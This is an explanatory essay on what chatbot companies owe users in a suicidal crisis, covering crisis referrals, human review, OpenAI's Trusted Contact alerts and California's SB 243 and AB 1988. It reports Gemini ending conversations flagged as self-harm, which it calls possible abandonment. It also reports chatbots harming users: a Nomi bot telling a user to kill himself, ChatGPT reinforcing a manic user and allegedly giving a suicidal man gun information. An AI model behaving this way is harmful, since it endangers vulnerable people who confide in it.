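# What chatbot companies owe users in a mental health crisis, and when they may alert someone else

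## What a chatbot company can do when a user is in crisis

Some people who use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write about wanting to die. The company that offers the chatbot has to decide in advance how to respond. The chatbot can reply kindly and do nothing more, or it can give the number of a crisis line. The company can also tell someone else, such as a relative or the police. Lawmakers, clinicians, courts and the companies themselves disagree about which of these a company owes its users, and since 2025 the disagreement has led to lawsuits, statutes and competing product designs. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an alert that adult users can choose to turn on. A Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 requires chatbot companies to contact someone when a user is in danger.

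In an invented conversation, a woman tells a chatbot late in the evening that work is going badly and that she hardly sleeps. A sensible reply about work and sleep is enough. Some messages later, she writes that she feels cut off from people and has become a burden to her family. She has not mentioned death, but a clinician would take notice. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists both feelings among the implicit signs of suicide risk. The chatbot could ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide. Then she writes that she would be glad not to wake up tomorrow, and the chatbot should now give her a helpline number. When she says she has been thinking of killing herself and asks about methods, the chatbot should refuse to give any, and the company's software may pass the conversation to a member of staff. Last,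 she writes that she has chosen a day. The company could now alert someone she knows, or the emergency services, if it has a name, a phone number or an address.

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of suicide. It is passive if the person wishes to be dead, as when the woman hopes not to wake up, and active if the person thinks of killing herself, with or without a plan. The stages after active ideation are planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. Real conversations seldom follow this order. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move toward crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. The best predictors of a later suicide are earlier attempts and earlier self-injury, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

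### The responses in order of intrusion

The table runs from the mildest response to the most intrusive. A provider can combine them, and usually does.

| Response | Who reads the conversation in order to respond | Who learns that the user may be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Nobody; software only | Nobody |
| Refusal to give methods | Nobody; software only | Nobody |
| Crisis referral (a helpline, text line or emergency number) | Nobody; software only | Nobody, unless the user makes contact |
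| Interrupted conversation | Nobody; software only | Nobody |
| Human review | The provider's reviewers | The provider's staff |
| Alert to a parent or emergency contact | Usually reviewers, before the alert goes out | The parent or contact |
| Call to emergency services | Probably reviewers, before the call | Police or ambulance crew, and whoever is present when they arrive |

The two mildest measures depend on how the provider has trained its model. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, with separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to block replies that break the rules. It also admitted that ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards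 should have stopped. OpenAI has since worked on this problem with "safety summaries", described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short notes on worrying things a user said earlier, kept for a limited time so that the model can interpret later requests in light of them. In OpenAI's own tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates improved the rate of safe replies by 50%. The test cases were built to be hard, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users get bad answers.

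A chatbot company can refer a user to crisis help in the chatbot's reply or in a separate notice. Anthropic runs a small classifier on active Claude conversations, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, the user sees a banner with helplines for their country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the user may also see a link to a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through such moments. Anthropic deliberately made the trigger broad, so the banner also appears for people who are writing fiction about suicide or want advice on helping a friend. That is reasonable for a banner, which a novelist can easily ignore, but the same trigger would be a poor basis for contacting the novelist's family.

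Interrupting a conversation to protect a user also takes away her chance to keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, when Google's Gemini received a prompt that its filters rated as probably about self-harm, it redirected the user to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. They argue that cutting a user off this way may amount to abandoning her and be a harm in itself. Clinical opinion seems to support them. In a 2025 study that they summarize, Santos and colleagues had four licensed mental health professionals define a safe response, and one of its five elements was an invitation to keep talking. Few of the six models in the study consistently offered one. ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break after a long session is a much weaker form of interruption.

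Human review is the first point at which a person learns what the user has written. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly covers how it handles threats of violence, OpenAI explained that its reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time, within secure systems that limit their access. For a time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

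A company can alert someone without revealing the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in OpenAI feature in which ChatGPT first warns the user that the company may notify their contact. Reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they are worried, the contact receives a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get similar notices and cannot read the chats. However, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts in 2026 and received no alerts. Anthropic, which requires users of Claude to be adults, describes no alert to a contact in its published protocol, though it has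 an internal procedure for cases that other people report to it.

Chatbot providers have avoided calling the emergency services. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases. Helplines do sometimes send the police when they judge the danger imminent. According to the primer, some callers dread this because a police visit may end in an involuntary psychiatric hold, or in violence against people from groups that police are more likely to hurt.

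### Crises other than suicide

Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Clinicians distinguish this from suicidality, although the two often occur in the same person and self-injury raises the later risk of suicide. Someone who self-injures may need other ways to bear a painful feeling, while someone who is suicidal needs a safety plan and distance from the means of suicide. Providers mostly treat the two alike, in part because software has trouble detecting intent. Anthropic's classifier screens for both, and OpenAI sends its Trusted Contact alerts for "self-harm" in general.

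Psychosis and mania fit the ladder of responses less well. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* repeats definitions in which psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania brings grandiose ideas and more energy with less need for sleep. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, concludes that he is invincible and says he can drive around the clock. He and everyone else on the road are in danger, but he has said nothing about self-harm. In August 2025 OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might treat such a remark as playful and reinforce it by asking curious questions.

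So far, the main remedy is for the model to reply better. It should tell the sleepless driver that going without sleep is dangerous and that he should rest before he does anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing her thoughts. The reply plainly denies this, takes her through a calming exercise and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. Trusted Contact, as OpenAI describes it, responds only to talk of self-harm, so the driver's contact would not be alerted. OpenAI describes its alerts to parents more broadly, as a response to "acute distress", which could cover a manic teenager.

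### How many users are affected

The best-known figures come from the same October 2025 post, in which OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The post doesn't include the number of users. The Australian Psychological Society applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used a later count of 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million for the first group.

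Newer figures exist only for the total number of users. According to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that over a billion people use ChatGPT, but did not say that they use it every week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the 2025 percentages that September for the share of users in crisis. Both the models and the people who use them have changed since 2025.

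These percentages cover users whose text matched a description that OpenAI wrote. The woman in the invented conversation would certainly be included in the 0.15% when she chose a day, but probably not when she hoped not to wake up, because passive ideation is not planning or intent. The figure therefore leaves out many people who are suffering. It also includes some who are in no danger. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, much as even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The percentages cannot be added together, because one user can fall into both categories. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because the same people may return from one week to the next, and nobody outside the company knows how many do. The estimate also doesn't show how many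 of the users it covers go on to attempt suicide.

Even so, the rough scale affects what a provider can do. It can show a banner to 1.2 million people a week at almost no cost. If reviewers read the conversations of only one in a hundred of them, they would have 12,000 users to assess every week. A provider that relies on human review must therefore set the threshold for review far higher than the threshold for showing a helpline number.

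### Why a chatbot is unlike a therapist, a helpline or a social network

A therapist is licensed and has a legal duty of care to the patient. She can ask about earlier attempts, and she may have to break confidentiality when the danger is imminent. A helpline volunteer has usually trained for this kind of conversation, and the caller has chosen to have it. A despairing post on a social network generally has an audience, so a friend may see it and call. A chatbot conversation has no such audience, and no licensing board oversees it. It is available at any hour and may have begun weeks earlier with a question about a cover letter. The provider also keeps a written record of it, which lacks the protection American law gives to medical files. Users may think this record is more private than it is. It can be read for safety review, and *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked OpenAI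 documents that people also read users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and her best friend had not known how ill she was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Months later the friend searched her laptop and found the log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages, as her mother told NPR. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. She kept her suicidal thoughts from everyone who could have acted on them, and she might have kept them from ChatGPT too if she had expected someone at OpenAI to read her chats and call her parents. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they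 fear being taken to a hospital against their will.

There are four main positions on what a provider owes a user in crisis. The first is that it should reply well, refer the user to people trained to help, and do no more. The second is that each adult should decide in advance who may be told, if anyone, which is the principle of Trusted Contact. The third is that the law should require the provider to contact someone when the danger is grave, whatever the user prefers, as China's law now does. The fourth is that courts should judge afterwards whether the provider took reasonable care. The parents of the teenager Adam Raine asked for this when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, and KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that other bereaved families were seeking the same in San Francisco in December 2026. Opponents of any third-party alerts reply that some people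 confide in a chatbot because nobody else will hear of it, and that these people will stop confiding altogether once that is no longer true.

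## The case for referral to a crisis line as the whole duty

Companion chatbots keep up a human-like relationship with the user. Most American states that regulate them require the provider to notice when a user talks about suicide, keep the chatbot from making matters worse and refer the user to a crisis line. The provider usually doesn't have to tell anyone else. There is a good case for requiring nothing more, though some lawmakers see these duties as a first step.

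A chatbot company knows little about the person typing. When the woman in the invented conversation writes that she has chosen a day, the company has her words, an email address and perhaps a phone number. It doesn't know whether she has attempted suicide before, whether she is alone, or whether her husband is someone she would want with her or the reason she wants to die. Someone at a crisis line can ask her. A referral also lets her choose whom to tell, while a company that alerts a relative has to guess who is safe and can't take back the alert if it guesses wrong.

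A mistaken referral also does little harm, as when the novelist sees a banner, so the provider can show a crisis line's number on weak evidence. The woman would then see it when she first says she hopes not to wake up, well before she names a day, while an alert to her family would come later, if at all.

A regulator can check fairly easily whether a chatbot showed a helpline number, but it is much harder to judge whether a company chose the right moment to phone a user's relative. A small company with no trained reviewers could hardly attempt to make that choice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, takes a similar position. It supports connecting people in crisis with help but warns that compulsory human review would put users' privacy at risk (CCIA, 2026).

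Referral still leaves room for stronger action, because a helpline may send the police. The person who makes that decision has usually trained for the work and has been in contact with the caller.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, puts most of this view into practice. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

**Who is covered.** The law applies to anyone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect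 the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do, whatever the company calls it. Legislative staff agree, and give ChatGPT and Gemini as examples in *AB 1988* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a later bill. They also read "platform" to mean a service that offers several chatbots, so a company with only one could argue that it is exempt.

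In California, a provider may not now let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The committee's analysis illustrates the need for one with an incident from January 2025, when a chatbot made by the company Nomi AI told the podcast host Al Nowatzki to kill himself. When he reported it, a company representative answered that Nomi did not want to "censor" the bot.

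Read literally, though, the wording could discourage providers from letting a chatbot discuss suicide at all, and the law also requires them to report on how they "prohibit" responses about suicidal ideation. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the safest chatbot gives the number and changes the subject. But the clinicians in the Santos study wanted a safe response to include an invitation to keep talking.

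The protocol must include a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, when the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law does not define these terms, so it is unclear whether a wish not to wake up counts. It also does not specify what form the notification must take. A hotline named in ChatGPT's reply, Claude's banner and the redirection that Gemini used in early 2026 all seem to satisfy the clause, although a user in distress would experience them very differently.

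Providers must publish details of the protocol on their websites. From July 1, 2027, they must also report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Each report gives the number of referral notifications in the previous calendar year and describes the provider's protocols, without identifying users. The office posts the data online. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not define them.

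SB 243 lets anyone injured by a provider's violation of the law sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages of either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a provider had a sound protocol and showed the notice, and the user died anyway, the family would have little basis to sue under SB 243.

The last section of California's SB 243 makes the law's obligations cumulative, so a provider that complies with them still has whatever duties other law imposes. A bereaved family can bring an ordinary negligence claim even if the hotline number appeared on the screen every time. Referral is therefore a minimum in California, and a legislator who wanted it to be the whole duty would have to add a clause protecting companies that comply.

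Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors and keeps the protocol and referral for all users. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), is less strict. When a provider determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar line. A provider can meet this duty without telling a parent, unless it later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. So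 California still accepts referral as a response to the most urgent cases involving children, if the child can reach a counselor directly.

### How the other states compare

By mid-2026 about a dozen states had laws of this kind. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts twelve in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) but names only eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The twelfth may be New Hampshire, which Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists among the states where private citizens can sue under such a law. In June, Arizona's governor had just vetoed a bill, but one in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature, so the total may have risen slightly since.

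According to MultiState, all of these laws require a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a resource such as 988. The table compares five states' laws by what a user must express to trigger the protocol and who can sue a provider. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What the user expresses | Who can enforce it |
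|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Injured people, through private suits |
| New York, Article 47 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | The attorney general |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including self-harm related to eating disorders | The attorney general and private citizens |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including intent | The attorney general and private citizens |
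| Connecticut, SB 5 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and also harm to others or imminent violence | The attorney general |

The additions give providers more to watch for. In Connecticut, a provider must respond to a user who threatens his neighbor, though a suicide line is a poor fit for that user. In Washington, a user who talks about starving herself may require a response even if she has never mentioned death. Oregon's word "intent" is harder to apply because users may not write what they intend. Hanson points out that software would have to infer intent from indirect signals, and some states' privacy laws restrict such inferences about health.

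The states also differ on the methods a provider must use. Several of the newer laws require "evidence-based" methods, as California's does. Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise" in the response, which Hanson says may be no clearer. She knows of no accurate, widely validated way to predict suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. A provider therefore cannot be sure that its method will satisfy a regulator. This weakens the claim that referral is a clear rule, because a regulator can easily check whether the software showed a crisis line number, but not whether it should have.

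Coverage varies more than the table suggests. MultiState reports that most of the laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, and that several apply only to chatbots that ask emotional or personal questions unprompted. An assistant that waits for the user to speak might fall outside those laws. Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, as her therapist. It makes little sense for a duty to refer people in crisis to depend on whether the chatbot asked about their feelings first. In 2026 an industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, asked the state's lawmakers to adopt New York's definition of a companion chatbot because it considered California's too broad.

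Technology companies have long complained that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and critics of state regulation want Congress to replace the state rules with a national framework. MultiState found that states were moving toward similar rules on companion chatbots while comprehensive federal legislation was stalled. As of June 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law that would override the state protocols. A federal law could still override them, and a company that wants its duty to end at referral would have reason to ask for one.

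### California's proposal to pause the conversation

None of the state laws in Hanson's review sets a threshold at which a provider must end a conversation. A California bill, AB 1988, came close to setting one. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026 as the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act. Her first version would have stopped the chatbot for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated talk of self-harm after a warning.

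She rewrote the bill in April, and GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), on a legislative tracking site, includes the amended text. The text relies on a "credible crisis expression", a statement that in context reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. A keyword alone would not be enough. After the first such statement, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support at once, tell them that many people feel relief after a short talk with a counselor, and display the ways to reach 988. It would also warn them that a second such statement within 72 hours would trigger a pause. If they made one, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the conversation, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user a diagnosis or risk assessment.

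According to the bill's findings, suicidal moments more often involve acute distress and rumination than fixed intent, and crisis counseling research shows that a break can reduce impulsive acts. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argued that chatbots cannot give proper care to people in crisis. In the *Bill Analysis* (2026), staff at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting the bill.

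The April version had a serious flaw. It replaced a 20-minute pause with one that had no maximum length, because the bill set no deadline for the moderator. A provider with nobody on duty at night might leave a user looking at a hotline number until morning. The warning could also teach users who want to keep talking to hide what they feel, since they would learn from the first message what not to write again.

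CCIA objected for different reasons. It argued that the definition could cover speech by people who were not in crisis, that human review could expose sensitive conversations, and that a fixed script would keep companies from updating their responses as clinical practice improves. The last objection has some merit, since the bill prescribed much of the content of each message. But a pause that led straight to a trained person might well help some users, and the research behind the bill's findings on breaks deserves a proper test with chatbots. The bill, however, required moderators only to be employees or agents of the company, not counselors.

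Readers of AB 1988 also disagreed about whether it required alerts. The bill required providers to publish a policy for responding to crises, "including" a policy of notifying appropriate contacts or authorities. The Board's staff took this to mean that every policy must provide for such notices. The Assembly committee's staff treated them as one option among several and stressed that the bill did not dictate an outcome. On the Board staff's reading, the bill would have moved California partway from referral toward alerting third parties.

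The Assembly passed the bill in May. In the Senate, Pellerin cancelled three committee hearings in June, including one on June 26 that was listed as the final hearing. The bill appears to have died there, and the legislature has since begun a new two-year session. Two other proposals stalled on August 30. Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had SB 300, another bill on companion chatbots, moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla did the same with AB 2023, a children's safety bill parallel to Adam's Law, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). SB 243 still defines the duty owed to adults in California.

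### Whether people use the helplines they see

The view assumes that some of the people who see a helpline number will use it, which is hard to check. There seems to be no public figure for how many chatbot users do, and a provider's own records may not show it either. For example, it is unclear even from the full log of Sophie Rottenberg's conversations whether she ever contacted the line that ChatGPT recommended.

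California's yearly reports count notifications, so they will not settle the question. If ChatGPT showed one notice a week to each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate, the total would pass 62 million in a year without showing how many people called. A company could raise its count by showing the banner to more people who are not in distress, such as novelists. A low count might mean that few users were in distress or that the software missed them. Hanson describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without a plan or a time, and the model treated this as philosophy and gave no crisis resources. The yearly count would not include that failure.

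A provider could learn more by recording how many people tap the link to a helpline, although someone may tap it without reaching anyone, or call from another phone. A better study would show different messages to randomly chosen groups and later ask those who agreed to take part whether they had contacted anyone. It should also ask how they were doing, since a message could increase calls without reducing suicide attempts.

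Many users are likely to dismiss the message. Someone writing to a chatbot at night has often already decided against calling a stranger. Some people fear that a helpline will send the police. Others have seen the same number many times, perhaps after a remark that was not serious, and may have stopped noticing it. The committee's analysis of AB 1988 includes a case that challenges the view that referral is enough. According to a lawsuit, a 26-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in August 2025 that his preparations were complete and described the steps he was about to take. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died by suicide. Under a law that required only referral, the company would have met its duty by showing him another hotline notice, even if he closed it.

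Supporters of the view can answer part of this. The Florida complaint also accuses ChatGPT of giving the man information about buying and using a gun. The committee lists eleven cases linking a chatbot to suicide or self-harm, and most concern what the chatbot wrote or the attachment it encouraged. Only the Florida entry mentions a failure to alert anyone. If the allegations are true, better replies might have done more for most of these people than a call to their families. However, the list comes from lawsuits and news reports, and lawyers have reason to focus on what a product did. It can't be used to estimate how many people died after a chatbot answered them well but no relative learned of the danger.

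Supporters can also point out that much of the complaint about dismissed messages concerns careless ones, and that a referral can be more than a phone number in a gray box. Adam's Law calls for "streamlined access" when a child is in imminent danger, and an adult could have the same one-tap connection. The chatbot could ask the woman whether she would be willing to call and, if not, what worries her about it. If she is afraid of the police, it could tell her when a helpline might send them and offer a text line. It could stay in the conversation while she decides and bring up the call again later.

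If only one in a hundred people who saw a crisis line notice contacted a counselor, that would still lead to many conversations for very little money and with almost no loss of privacy. A low rate of use therefore doesn't by itself make alerts the better choice. Alerts have to be judged by their own results, including the people who stop confiding in the chatbot because of them.

None of this helps the man who has closed every notice and says he is ready. Supporters have to accept that the company will sometimes keep to itself a danger that nobody close to the user knows about. They can defend this silence as necessary for people to speak freely, or as respect for an adult's decision. The second defense is weak when the decision comes from a crisis that may pass within hours. It would be stronger if he had been able to say, before the crisis, whether he wanted someone to know.

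## The case for letting users choose in advance who is told

OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets adults name one person in advance. If a user later seems to be in danger, the company may tell that person. Supporters of this approach agree that a company shouldn't pick a relative on its own, because it can't know who is safe to tell. But the user usually knows, and the company can ask her while she is well.

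### How Trusted Contact works

Suppose the woman in the invented conversation turns the feature on in March, when she is well, and picks her sister. In ChatGPT's settings she enters her sister's name, email address and, optionally, phone number, then ticks a consent box. The sister must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The woman can't add a second person as a backup. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises her to talk to her sister first and suggests wording, such as asking whether her sister would be comfortable checking in if a message ever came.

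The sister then gets an invitation that explains the role. She has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until she does. She doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If she declines or doesn't respond in time, ChatGPT asks the woman to choose someone else but doesn't tell her which happened.

In June the woman writes that she has chosen a day. Software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests a few ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation, ideally within the hour, and decides whether to send the alert. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the conversation goes to reviewers only if the woman has received the warning, so the company shouldn't contact her sister without warning her first. But OpenAI describes no second message confirming that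 an alert went out, so she may spend the night not knowing whether her sister has been told.

Trusted Contact works on personal accounts in most countries but not in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the versions for workplaces and universities. A student who named her sister on her personal account gets no protection from it when she confides in her university's ChatGPT. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature didn't work in voice mode either, and that the company was working on this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list new voices and other changes to voice mode in the weeks up to October 30, but they don't mention adding Trusted Contact. It probably still didn't work in voice mode by then, though companies don't announce every change in release notes.

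It is also a little unclear which crises trigger an alert. When OpenAI launched the feature, it promised alerts about self-harm. Its help pages now describe the trigger as talk of suicide. Someone who cuts herself with no wish to die fits the first description but not clearly the second. OpenAI may have narrowed the feature or only changed the wording. Neither description covers the sleepless driver who thinks he is invincible.

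### From a suggestion in 2025 to a product in 2026

The idea appeared in public in August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In a post about people in distress, the company wrote that it was exploring one-click messages or calls to the user's saved contacts, with suggested wording to make starting the conversation less daunting. The user would still have to act. More tentatively, OpenAI suggested letting people opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone for them "in severe cases". It was also considering letting teenagers, with their parents' oversight, name an emergency contact.

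OpenAI first built alerts for the parents of teenagers, then introduced Trusted Contact for adults on May 7, 2026. The feature combines the two ideas from August 2025. ChatGPT first suggests what the user might say to their contact, and OpenAI messages the contact only if reviewers are worried. This also gave OpenAI a way to respond in cases it was unwilling to refer to the police, since messaging someone the user has chosen is much easier to reconcile with privacy than sending the police.

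### Why choosing in advance might be better

Consent means more when a person gives it with a clear head. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention nonprofit that organizes peer groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues asked some members how chatbots could serve them better. Whiteside told NPR that they wanted to name someone in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", whom they could turn to when the thoughts became overwhelming. They know what a crisis does to their judgment, so their wish deserves a good deal of weight. But they had already joined a group where people talk about suicide, which makes them more open than many users.

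The argument works less well when the user first hears of the feature in a crisis. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to someone who is in serious distress and typing about suicidal thoughts. She would be choosing under the same pressure that advance consent is supposed to avoid. The feature also might not help her in that crisis, because it doesn't take effect until the contact accepts.

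A user can also rule out people a company might consider obvious contacts. The woman can pass over her husband and pick her sister, a friend from work, or nobody. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that a settings page can't replicate working out with a trained clinician who the contacts should be. People sometimes choose badly, and the person they love most may also be the one most likely to panic. Even so, a user's choice is likely to be better than a guess by a company that has never met the user or the contact.

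Another advantage is that the contact learns very little. The woman may have told ChatGPT about an affair or a debt, but her sister doesn't learn about either. This limits the damage from a false alarm. If the woman was drafting a short story, the alert leads to an awkward phone call, which is much less unpleasant than having her family read the draft.

The feature also gives the user two chances to tell her sister herself that she may need help. The first is when she asks her sister to take the role, since it is hard to explain the request without admitting that she might one day need help. The second is when ChatGPT warns her in June and suggests how to start the conversation. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the feature partly on these grounds in OpenAI's announcement, saying that identifying a trusted person in advance can make it easier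 to reach out later. If the woman phones her sister as soon as she sees the warning, the alert adds little. Trials of nominated supporters can test whether a call from a sister also prevents suicide attempts.

Asking someone to be a contact opens a conversation for some users, but having to ask will stop others from signing up. Lockman pointed out that people who are seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. The woman in the invented conversation wrote that about her family, and asking her sister to be on call would feel like adding to the burden. Sophie Rottenberg told her parents around Thanksgiving 2024 that she was depressed, according to NPR, but she kept her suicidal thoughts for ChatGPT. She seems unlikely to have sent either parent an invitation that mentioned suicide. Supporters can consistently reply that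 users are also free to name nobody, but those users are left with only a helpline number.

### Two older ways of planning for a crisis

Clinicians have long asked patients to prepare for a crisis while they are well. The most common tool is the safety plan. In the version by psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the patient and a clinician write down the warning signs of a crisis, things the patient can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, professionals to call, and ways to put dangerous objects out of reach. The patient keeps the plan and follows its steps in order when the warning signs appear.

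The digital plan that Anthropic offers Claude users comes from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. The plan is anonymous and takes about five minutes to write, and Koko receives nothing from the user's conversations with Claude. Anthropic recommends that users write it when they feel "a little steadier", for much the same reason Whiteside's groups gave.

A safety plan lists people the patient can ask for help, but she has to contact them herself. Trusted Contact lets the company write to someone the user has chosen, such as her sister, even if she hasn't contacted her sister herself. This could be a real gain for someone who freezes in a crisis. But a safety plan usually lists several people, so the patient can try the next if the first doesn't answer, while OpenAI allows only one contact, who may be unreachable. A clinician who helps with a plan can also ask what happened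 the last time the patient called her sister, and may learn that the sister is a poor choice.

A psychiatric advance directive is a legal document for a more extreme situation. In it, a person states what treatment she wants or refuses if a mental illness later leaves her unable to decide. She might accept one drug and refuse another, or name a hospital. In many places she can also appoint someone to make decisions for her. The directive takes effect once she has lost capacity, the ability to understand a decision and weigh it. Normally a clinician who has examined her determines whether she has lost it. Doctors can often override her wishes in an emergency.

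The directive is the better model for the principle behind Trusted Contact, because in both cases other people act on an instruction the person gave earlier. But no clinician examines a ChatGPT user before the alert goes out. Reviewers judge from text whether the user is in danger, not whether she can decide for herself. Many suicidal people understand their situation and would pass a legal test of capacity. The looser standard is tolerable because the consequences are much smaller. A directive can lead to medication or a hospital stay, while Trusted Contact leads to a message asking someone to check in.

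### When the user changes her mind

The woman agreed in March that her sister could be told. Late one night in June, ChatGPT warns her that her sister may soon be told, and she opens the settings and removes her as a contact. Should the company respect what she wanted in March or what she wants now?

Philosophers and psychiatrists use the term "Ulysses contract" for an instruction that a person asks others to follow even if she later objects. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Some laws allow such contracts. In Washington State, a person who writes a mental health directive chooses whether she can revoke it after losing capacity, and she is bound by it unless she reserves that power. Gamblers do something similar when they put themselves on an exclusion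 list for six months and can't take themselves off early.

There is a strong argument for treating the March decision this way. The woman made it because she expected a night like this one, and if the arrangement ends as soon as she objects, it fails her in the situation it was meant for. Suicidal crises often pass within hours, and her wish to keep her sister away may pass too. If OpenAI sends an alert she didn't want, she may be furious and lose some trust in her sister or in ChatGPT, but her death, which could follow if OpenAI stays silent, would be far worse and irreversible.

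The argument on the other side is that the woman may have had a good reason to remove her sister. Perhaps since March the sister has repeated an earlier confidence to the whole family, started drinking, or begun living with a man the woman is afraid of. In that case, the timing shows only that the warning reminded her to make the change. The company has no way to find out. The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and a directive like Washington's binds someone only after others have found that she lacks capacity. A reviewer with a transcript and a one-hour target is in no position to make that finding.

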